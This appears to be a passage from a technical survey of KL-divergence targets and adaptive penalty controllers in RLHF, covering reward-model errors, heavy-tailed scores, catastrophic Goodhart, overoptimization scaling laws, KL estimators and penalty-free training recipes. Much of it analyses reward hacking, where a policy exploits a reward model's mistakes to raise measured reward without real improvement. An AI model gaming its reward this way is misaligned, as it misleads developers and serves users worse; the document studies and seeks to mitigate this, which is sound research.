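Lee and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from four language models. ε-DPO outperformed ordinary DPO and most of the other variants tested on three chatbot benchmarks. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had an automatic judge compare its answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. They found that ε-DPO gave a better trade-off between divergence and win rate there than TR-DPO, an earlier method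 that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy.

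## Reward errors and extreme scores under a fixed divergence

A policy can stay within its divergence target and still earn reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Below, the measured reward is the score that training maximizes, and the intended reward is the quality the developer wants. If extreme scores are rare enough, a target of D nats limits how far the measured reward can rise. The target's effect on the intended reward depends on which responses the reward model misjudges, and by how much.

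### A ceiling on the measured reward

Mroueh's limit of σ·√(2D) on the rise in mean reward, the square-root bound, applies to rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference model. This means that, for some number σ and every λ,

log E_π_ref[ exp(λ·(r − μ)) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2

where μ is the mean score. For a bell curve the two sides are equal and σ is the standard deviation. Every bounded reward also qualifies, with a suitable σ.

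The bound follows from the dual formula. With λ = 1/β, the sub-Gaussian condition makes the dual function no larger than the dual function for a normal distribution, which has a minimum of μ + σ·√(2D). At a divergence of 6 nats, the mean therefore rises by at most 3.46σ.

Somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, add a term c·D to the ceiling, where c measures how slowly the tail falls. If scores exceed a minimum by an exponentially distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, both σ and c are 1. At 6 nats, the ceiling is 9.46 and the tilted policy gains 8.22.

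The bound does not show whether a higher score reflects a gain in the intended reward. Mroueh derives a second ceiling, for the intended reward, by assuming that the reward model overestimates more as the policy moves away from the reference model. This ceiling is the square root minus a term proportional to a KL divergence, and Mroueh uses it to explain why the intended reward can fall late in training. But the growing overestimate is an assumption, and a ceiling does not guarantee any improvement.

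A guarantee of improvement needs a limit on the errors themselves. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the intended gain falls short of the measured gain by at most 2ε at any divergence. Mroueh applies this reasoning to best-of-n. Such a limit is hard to establish because ε has to cover every possible response, including those nobody has scored.

### One extreme score

Suppose the ordinary responses to a prompt have standard normal scores, and one other response, with a reference probability of 10^−9, scores 100 because the reward model badly overrates it. The table gives calculated values for the tilted policy in several settings.

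| Setting | β | Share of the extreme response | Rise in mean score among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 6 nats, no extreme response | 0.29 | – | 3.46 |
| Target of 6 nats | 5.0 | 32% | 0.20 |
| Target of 1 nat | 5.6 | 5.8% | 0.18 |
| Fixed β of 0.29 | 0.29 | almost 100% | 3.46, but they almost never appear |
| Target of 6 nats, scores clipped at 5 | 0.28 | 0.01% | 3.45 |

At a fixed β of 0.29, the extreme response takes practically all the probability, and the policy ends up 20.7 nats from the reference model. A target of 6 nats prevents this, because the class-probability bound keeps a response this rare from becoming certain. But nearly all of the policy's divergence still comes from the extreme response. The other responses account for about 0.01 of the 6 nats, and their scores hardly improve.

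The last nat used to make the extreme response more likely raises the mean reward by about 5, which is the value of β. Ordinary improvements add much less per nat, so training doesn't favor them. A stricter target doesn't help. At 1 nat, the extreme response appears less often, but β is still above 5 and the other responses gain even less.

Normalization wouldn't help, since the extreme response raises the standard deviation only from 1 to 1.000005. The square-root bound still applies, but σ must now be about 15.5 to satisfy its condition, which gives a ceiling of 54 on the rise in mean measured reward. The actual rise is 32.

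Measures of average accuracy would not reveal the error either. If the extreme response should score 0 and all other scores are correct, the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference samples is 0.003, but its average error on the tuned policy's samples is 32. Aminian and colleagues use an error measure with an adjustable parameter that ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error. In this example, those two values are 0.00001 and 10,000.

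Training can only exploit the extreme response after sampling it. Two million samples from the reference model, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used in a style run, would have a 0.2% chance of including it. Until the response is sampled, a run would settle near β = 0.29 and appear normal. But the policy may become more likely to produce the response in the meantime if training favours similar text. If there are many such responses, training is also more likely to sample at least one of them than any particular one.

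If training does find the response, β is then far too low, and the controller takes about 144 updates at its maximum rate to raise it from 0.29 to 5. During those updates, the penalized optimum gives the response much more than 32% of the probability, and nearly all of it for most of that time, though the policy may not move that far.

Clipping every score at 5 removes most of the damage in this example. The extreme response then ties with the best ordinary responses, which make up about 3 in 10 million, and the policy makes all of them about 100,000 times as likely. The policy produces the extreme response once in 10,000 samples, and the mean score rises almost as much as it would without that response. However, training no longer favors a response that deserves an 8 over one that deserves a 5.

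The clipping limit must be set according to the spread of scores on each prompt. If ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, a response with its score clipped to 5 would still be 500 standard deviations above the rest. A separate target of 6 nats for that prompt would again give the response about 32% of the probability. It would get about 5% if the prompt instead shared a β of 0.28 with other prompts.

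### Heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that this problem is more general. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has a mean reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

Their construction picks a high threshold t, raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scales the remaining probabilities down evenly. Since scores above the threshold are worth more than t each, the mean rises by roughly c or more. The cost in nats is at most about

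(c/t)·ln(1/P(r > t))

where P is the probability under the reference model. In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose that under the reference model, scores exceed t with probability t^−3 for every t above 1. Scores above 1,000 then have probability 10^−9. Raising this to 1% increases the mean reward by about 15 and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−5 also increases the mean by about 15, but increases the divergence by only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = e^−t, increasing the mean by about 10 would require close to 10 nats at any high threshold.

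Kwa and colleagues extend the result to text written one token at a time. Their policy multiplies the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor and those of all other responses by another. A model that generates text token by token can implement this policy, because suitable next-token probabilities reproduce any such distribution over complete responses.

If the intended reward has light tails and only the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, policies can reach arbitrarily high measured reward while their divergence from the reference model approaches zero and their intended reward approaches the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

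They also comment on controllers like Ziegler's. With a finite KL target, a light-tailed intended reward has a finite ceiling, but they think its actual gain will likely be close to zero. This is a conjecture based on a toy model in which the policy can adjust response quality, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. To gain more measured reward at the same divergence, the policy exploits larger errors and compensates by exploiting errors less often or lowering quality. Once the measured reward is large, lowering quality sacrifices much less reward.

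The same happens in the example with one extreme score. If that response scored 1,000 instead of 100, its share at 6 nats would still be about 32%, but β would be about 50 and the other responses would improve by only 0.02. A larger error therefore reduces what the policy gains from anything else.

### Errors with light tails

The intended reward is more likely to improve when errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The measured reward is V + X, where V is the intended reward and X is the error. The tilt exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent, the policy tilts V exactly as it would without error. Lowering β therefore always raises the mean of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β falls to zero.

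This theorem is stated for light tails in general, but exponential tails, which count as light, are an exception because the penalized objective has no optimum below a certain β. The table compares calculated values for two kinds of error at a fixed divergence. The intended reward is standard normal, and the errors are independent of it and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Shape of the errors | Target D | Rise in intended reward | Rise in error |
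|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 6 nats | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Bell curve | 24 nats | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Exponential upper tail | 6 nats | 0.89 | 7.8 |
| Exponential upper tail | 24 nats | 0.96 | 26.9 |

With exponential errors, β never falls below 1, so the intended reward can rise by at most 1, and almost all additional divergence increases the error. A divergence target can therefore waste most of the allowed divergence even without heavy-tailed errors.

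Whether errors are independent of the intended reward matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the intended reward is standard normal and errors occur only for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where they are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. But the highest measured scores belong almost entirely to middling responses with large errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality. The paper gives the limit of the intended reward as 0, but its formulas give 1, the top of the range in which errors occur.

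### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 Llama 2-chat responses with Starling. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama responses because Llama is a more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

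Samples of this size provide little information about very rare responses. The chance that 16,000 samples include the earlier example's response, which has probability 10^−9, is about 1 in 60,000. Kwa and colleagues' direct search reached rarer responses, but its highest-scoring sequence, with a reference probability of about 1 in 10^582, scored only 2.24. The search did not cover the whole space, and a stronger method might find higher scores.

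Kwa and colleagues note that any real reward model has a highest score, so its scores are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical test is whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very high values. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, because large errors could cancel out large differences in quality, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also expect errors in real reward models to depend on quality, in which case the guarantee for light-tailed errors no longer applies.

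### Measured and intended reward in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both kinds of reward by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimized the outputs of GPT-3-style language models for a small model's score, using PPO or best-of-n. The small model's score was the measured reward, and the gold model's score was the intended reward.

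The measured reward kept rising as the policies moved away from their starting point, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to zero divergence, where its slope is infinite.

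According to the formulas, setting the target divergence too high can erase the entire gain in gold reward. Gold reward returns to its initial level when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under best-of-n, and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher maximum.

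Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce this decline in the intended reward, because the intended reward would then rise in proportion to the measured reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so when extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues also cite dependence between errors and quality to explain how the decline can occur despite the light tails they measured.

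The right divergence target depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference model than best-of-n did to reach the same reward. In theory, the tilted policy earns the most measured reward at any given divergence, so the trained policies were well short of that optimum, and part of their divergence did not increase reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. KL was a better guide within one method. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, though only those two sizes were tested.

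### Early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a penalty for divergence from the initial model. In a separate set of runs, they added penalties with various fixed coefficients. At a given divergence, the penalty increased the measured reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so its effect on the gold reward was equivalent to stopping an unpenalized run early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

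The experiments did not include an adaptive controller. If the result carries over to one, a policy held at 6 nats would be no better for its users than a policy from an unpenalized run that stopped on reaching 6 nats. Its measured reward would be higher, so the gap between measured and intended reward would be larger. This is expected when a policy keeps training at a constant divergence, because it moves closer to the tilted policy for the measured reward, including that reward's errors.

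Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in limit on the size of each policy update seemed to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

### Later scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length changed the relation between divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

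The number of labelled comparisons may also limit how much divergence is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed intended reward. Let M be the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy within D nats can raise the intended reward by more than

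σ·√( 2·min{ D, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first part is the square-root bound. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data don't measure the quality of any other response. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and their expected maximum grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second part equals the first at 6.4 nats. A higher target could not raise the ceiling. Doubling the useful divergence would require roughly squaring pM. The value of p is illustrative because nobody can measure it directly. A real reward model also learns about similar responses from each comparison, which the simplified model rules out.

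Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model achieved. Growth with the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth with log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples to approximate tilted policies, so they do not show how a policy trained with a controller would behave.

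### Errors in the reference model

A faulty reward does more damage when the reference model also gives too much probability to the wrongly rewarded behaviour. Cohen and colleagues use this to explain why the teacher learned to say nothing.

In the extreme-score example, if a careful person would give the extreme response with probability 10^−30, a target of 6 nats from that person's distribution would limit the response to about 9% of samples. If the reference is instead an imperfect imitator that gives the response with probability 10^−9, the limit rises to 32% under the same target.

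Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that gives less probability to behaviours the person it imitates might never do. They describe it as enforcing the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". Staying close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only what that imitator knows the person would never do.

### Changing the penalty or the reward

A limit on the mean amplification, or equivalently on the chi-squared divergence, handles extreme scores much better than a KL limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the mean amplification is at most C, the measured reward can rise by at most √(C − 1) times its standard deviation under the reference model. This holds even for heavy-tailed rewards if their variance is finite. The policy in the earlier example that gained 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a mean amplification of about 100,000, so a limit of 403 rules it out.

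When a single response has the extreme score of 100, a policy that maximizes reward under a limit of 403 makes that response about 66,000 times as likely, so it appears once in about 15,000 samples. The average score of the other responses rises by 3.18 standard deviations. Every policy that meets this limit is also within 6 nats of the reference model, so the limit is stricter than a 6-nat KL target. It reduces the possible gain on ordinary responses by only about 8%, and it keeps the policy from using all of its allowed divergence on one error. These figures support the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues proposed for imperfect reward models.

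According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a KL penalty on individual actions can fail to prevent reward hacking, and propose penalizing changes in the states that the policy visits. Kwa and colleagues reply that this method is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors if it measures those changes with KL. They also show that the weakness isn't unique to KL. When a rule selects only responses that score above a threshold, the average intended reward falls back to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, provided the errors have sufficiently heavy tails.

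Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound must apply to each response's score, and Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the average close to the top of the sigmoid with almost no divergence. The penalty then favours policies that exploit a few extreme scores and otherwise stay close to the reference model. Bounds also discard information if the intended reward really has extreme values. For instance, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

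Another option is to collect new labels as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training distance d (measured as the square root of KL) into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, increases the final gold reward by b·d·log k. Ten stages would multiply the gain by 3.3 at the distance where gold reward would peak with a single reward model. They assume that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. They did not test this, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many stages.

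Wang and colleagues argue that divergence limits address the wrong part of the problem, because they restrict how far training can optimize a faulty reward without correcting it. The limits also suppress useful improvements. Their method, which minimizes worst-case regret over plausible rewards, adds a bonus to the training signal and uses no explicit KL penalty. In their tests, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Standard robust optimization, which maximizes the worst-case reward, reached 0.79.

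However, their method would not protect against the extreme score in the example. If one response outscores every other by more than the uncertainty budget δ, the exact solution gives it all the probability, because no correction within that budget would make another response better. A budget large enough to cover an error of 100 would make ordinary score differences almost irrelevant. The practical version adjusts δ during training based on the policy's KL divergence.

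## What training runs show, and which methods are in use

The tilted policy earns the most reward possible at a given divergence. A controller holds the divergence near its target, but training still has to find that policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested how well training does this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a reward they knew exactly, a classifier's log odds that a text was positive. For each coefficient β, they drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the tilted policy's reward without any training. They then plotted these estimates and PPO's results against KL.

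After 2 million sampled continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO's policies earned much less than the estimated best reward at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap. At larger divergences the policies' rewards kept rising, but the size of the gap there is unknown because the researchers could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum.

### Divergence that earns no reward

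A run can therefore stay at its target without reaching the tilted policy. Let π be the trained policy, and let π′ be the tilted policy with the same mean reward on a given prompt. The log ratio log(π′/π_ref) is a linear function of the reward, so it has the same average under π as under π′. It follows that

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π′‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π′)

The first term on the right is the smallest divergence at which any policy can achieve this reward, and the second is the additional divergence, which does not increase the reward.

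Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a policy 6 nats from the reference model has raised the mean score by 2.5. The best policy at 6 nats would have raised it by 3.46. A gain of 2.5 requires only 3.1 nats, so the other 2.9 nats are drift. For example, the policy might begin every response with a phrase that doesn't affect the score and that the reference model uses once in 18 responses.

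The limit on how often a behaviour can occur still applies to this policy, because its proof uses only the total KL divergence, but the formula for the amplification of individual responses does not. Under the tilted policy at 6 nats, every response that scores 5 standard deviations above the reference mean becomes about 82,000 times as likely. Under the policy with the fixed opening, such a response becomes about 210,000 times as likely if it starts with the phrase and never occurs otherwise.

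Longer training can remove drift that doesn't raise the reward, because the penalty subtracts β for each nat of it. If the policy drops the fixed opening, its KL falls below the target, the controller lowers β, and the policy can use the freed divergence to increase its reward. With a learned reward model, this doesn't clearly benefit users. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the measured reward but left their gold reward unchanged.

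The controller served its original purpose of making runs comparable. With a target of 8 nats, Ziegler and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons worked nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. In the style tasks, where people supplied the labels, a policy trained with 5,000 comparisons beat the untuned model in 88% of contexts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. It beat a policy trained with 20,000 comparisons in 48% and 47% of contexts, respectively. The researchers gave no error bars because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness between training runs, which matching the KL only partly removes.

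### Estimating KL from samples

One sample's log ratio, log(π/π_ref), can be far from the KL divergence, and it is negative when the sampled text is more probable under the reference model than under the policy. Hugging Face illustrates this with three tokens whose log ratios after one training step are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. Two are negative, although all three add up to 0.26.

Lambert refers to three estimators that Schulman described in 2020. Their usual formulas are

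k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The first estimator is the ordinary log ratio. The other two, k2 and k3, are never negative; for k3, this is because e^x is at least 1 + x for every x. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the two models are similar. The average of k3 is exactly the KL, because e^(−ℓ) equals π_ref/π, which averages 1 over the policy's samples. For the three tokens above, k2 totals 0.26 and k3 totals 0.23.

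Which formula suits a controller depends on whether the code applies it to the whole response or to each token. The table gives calculated values for a true divergence of 6 nats, assuming all log ratios are normally distributed. The single-token columns also assume 24 independent tokens with 0.25 nats each.

| Estimator | Whole response: average | Whole response: standard deviation | Summed over tokens: average | Summed over tokens: standard deviation |
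|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| k2 | 24 | 22 | 6.75 | 1.9 |
| k3 | 6.0 | 403 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

On whole responses, k2 gives an estimate four times the true divergence, and a controller with a target of 6 nats would hold the policy at 2.6 nats. k3 is useless there because its correct average depends on very rare samples with large negative log ratios. Most batches would contain too few of these samples and give an estimate that is too low, and an occasional batch would give one that is far too high.

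k3 is the best of the three estimators when applied to each token, with about half the noise of k1 and no bias. Its advantage shrinks if most of the divergence falls on one or two tokens. The choice hardly matters for a controller with large batches, since averaging k1 over 1,024 responses leaves an error of about 0.1 nats.

Noise also cannot explain a negative average once the policy is far from the reference model. At 6 nats, the average of k1 over 128 responses has a standard deviation of 0.3, so an average below zero would be more than 20 standard deviations below the mean. Near the start of training, negative averages are common but do no extra harm, because β would fall at its maximum rate anyway.

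A persistently negative reading suggests that the samples do not come from the policy that the code scores. If the samples come from some other distribution μ, the average log ratio is

E_μ[ log(π/π_ref) ] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

This is negative whenever μ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. Suppose the reference model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the policy gives it 0.6, so the true divergence is 0.02 nats. If the generation code always picks the more likely option, every sample is A and contributes ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15.

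Sampling temperature can cause the same kind of mismatch. A language model divides its logits by the temperature before it samples, and a temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the reference model, so they sampled and scored the same distribution. Hugging Face notes that OpenAI's code divides the logits by the temperature when it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

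### Runs that strayed from the target

Even a correctly measured KL can change too fast for the controller, as it did in the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL that reached 17.5 nats. Hugging Face traces such spikes to one constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. PyTorch's version effectively shrinks this constant early in training, while TensorFlow's does not. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999, PyTorch's effective constant is about 3% of its nominal size at the first step and about 80% after a thousand steps.

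After two epochs of training, the approximate KL between the old and new policies was six times as large with PyTorch's Adam as with OpenAI's original setup, and PPO's clipping was active 4.4 times as often. One token became 1.8 times as likely, compared with at most 1.2 times under the original setup. When Hugging Face rewrote the optimizer in the TensorFlow style, the results nearly matched those of the original. The small GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the spikes appeared with GPT-2 XL. A developer could therefore copy the target, initial β and horizon exactly and still get a very different run.

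Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) blame the controller more directly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They trained a 125-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using PPO with Ziegler's controller and an initial β of 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through the run. They attribute this to the policy having moved so far from its starting point that the penalty grew to dominate the reward. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

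This is weak evidence against adaptive control. The ablation used one seed and was meant to support a rival method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA). Reward should also fall when a working controller pulls a policy back after an overshoot. If scores are normally distributed, the best possible gain is 4.90 standard deviations at a divergence of 12 nats and 3.46 at 6, so a return from 12 to 6 must reduce reward even if nothing goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller. The instability was worst in small models, and with 6 billion parameters, PPO controlled the divergence slightly better than APA.

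APA uses a fixed coefficient. It fits the policy's log-probability for each token to the initial model's log-probability plus the token's estimated advantage divided by λ, which plays the role of β. The advantage is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Zhu and colleagues present having only one setting to tune as a benefit, since PPO needs careful tuning of several. However, they used a λ of 0.1 in most experiments and had to raise it to 1 to stabilize training for Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, which is the kind of manual adjustment a controller is meant to make unnecessary.

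### Recipes with a small penalty or none

Although β is hard to choose, most developers no longer use a controller. In the August 2026 version of his lecture, Lambert says that developers have gone back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. TRL's developers deleted their adaptive controller when they rewrote the library, but verl and a few other libraries still offer one.

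The recipes without a penalty mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, replaces the reward model. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. He shows a run in which OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, was trained without a penalty for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

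According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. He also describes TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. The team found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final version.

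The TMax team found that instability grew once an agent took more than 10 turns in an episode, and saw none below 5 turns. Lambert attributes the problem to a difference between the policy that generates the text and the policy that training updates. A long episode can begin with one version of the model and end with another, and the generation software can compute slightly different probabilities from the training software.

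Developers now try to control that gap instead. Lambert describes Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which estimates the total variation distance between the generating and the training policy at each token and ignores the gradient from tokens where the distance is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use their own rules to exclude tokens, based on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. None of these rules bounds the divergence from the reference model, since small differences between successive policies can accumulate over a run.

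A developer who trains without a penalty can still use the class-probability bound by sampling from the finished policy and scoring the samples under both models, but learns the divergence D only after training. If D is 60 nats, the bound allows any behaviour with a reference probability above e^(−60) to become certain, and the only remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint or train again.

### What keeps an unpenalized policy close

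Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model even without a KL penalty (β = 0). They consider a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. If a trainer samples from the current policy and keeps only the correct responses, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL from that policy of any distribution that is always correct. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the initial model.

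If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the reference model restricted to correct responses. In the earlier example with a 30% pass rate, no response becomes more than 3.3 times as likely, which is a much stronger guarantee than a target of 6 nats gives. But the theorem assumes a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two possible policies is also possible. Neural networks do not satisfy this in general, and the collapses in TMax show that real training can deviate from the theorem's prediction.

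Shenfeld and colleagues also studied how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's old ability.

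The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the initial and final models on the new task. In a smaller follow-up experiment with images, a three-layer network first learned both to classify clothing and to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and was then trained further only on the digits. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Lambert cites this figure, which comes from the image experiment. For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

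Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the network least, as measured by KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the final policy it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself. On the science questions, a variant that learned only from its own correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from its mistakes, which suggests that sampling from the current policy is what matters.

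These results concern the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's samples. A controller measures the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). In the image experiment the reverse KL was nearly as good a predictor, explaining 93% of the variation, but the two can differ greatly. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to responses the reference model produces.

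Reverse KL is more sensitive than forward KL to new behaviours. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 48% takes 6 nats of reverse KL but only 0.65 nats of forward KL. If the behaviour starts at one in a trillion, the reverse KL rises to 12.6 nats and the forward KL stays at 0.65. A limit on forward KL therefore protects abilities that the reference model already has, but it barely stops training from amplifying behaviours that the reference model almost never shows. A reverse KL target restrains that amplification somewhat, but it allows the policy to lose much of what the reference model can do.

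*Retaining by Doing* (2025), from a second group, reports a weaker connection between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and lost performance across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. In the table, which gives some of its results, GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method, with a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.05, and self-SFT is supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers.

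| Model and task | Method | Forward KL | Loss on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |

The Llama model trained on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL of 70.6 from its starting point with no loss on other tasks, while the Qwen model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 14% at a KL of only 3.0. No single divergence target would therefore have marked the limit of safe training for all of these runs. Within each task and model, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss, which is consistent with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues. But the two supervised methods did not always follow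 this pattern, and each KL estimate came from only 100 examples.

### Newer forms of adaptive control

Some researchers have carried the idea of a KL target over to direct preference optimization (DPO). Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, proposes DualLoop-DPO, in which two rules adjust β. The slow rule resembles Ziegler's:

β ← β·exp( η·(KL_avg − D)/D ), with η = 0.01 and D = 0.04

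DualLoop-DPO has an explicit KL target. It tracks KL_avg, a moving average of the measured divergence from the reference model. One rule leaves β unchanged if KL_avg is within 10% of the target, and it keeps β between 0.05 and 2. The fast rule multiplies β by 1 + 4H for each batch, where H measures the model's uncertainty. ε-DPO instead adjusts β for each pair of responses and has no target.

Chai used DualLoop-DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps. Two AI judges preferred the result to ordinary DPO with a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. The figure was 78% without the moving average and 80% without the fast rule. The comparison with ε-DPO is less clear, because GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO 91% of the time but Gemini 2.0 Flash only 64%. On prompts that tested safety, the judges preferred the model as it was before this training to DualLoop-DPO about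 70% of the time, though the other versions of DPO did even worse.

These results provide little evidence about the value of the divergence target, because Chai reports win rates but not the KL the runs reached, and all training used a single seed. The slow rule also had few steps in which to change β. If KL stayed near zero, β would fall by 1% per step and take about 70 of the 120 steps to go from its initial 0.1 to its minimum of 0.05. The fast rule can change β by a larger factor from one batch to the next.

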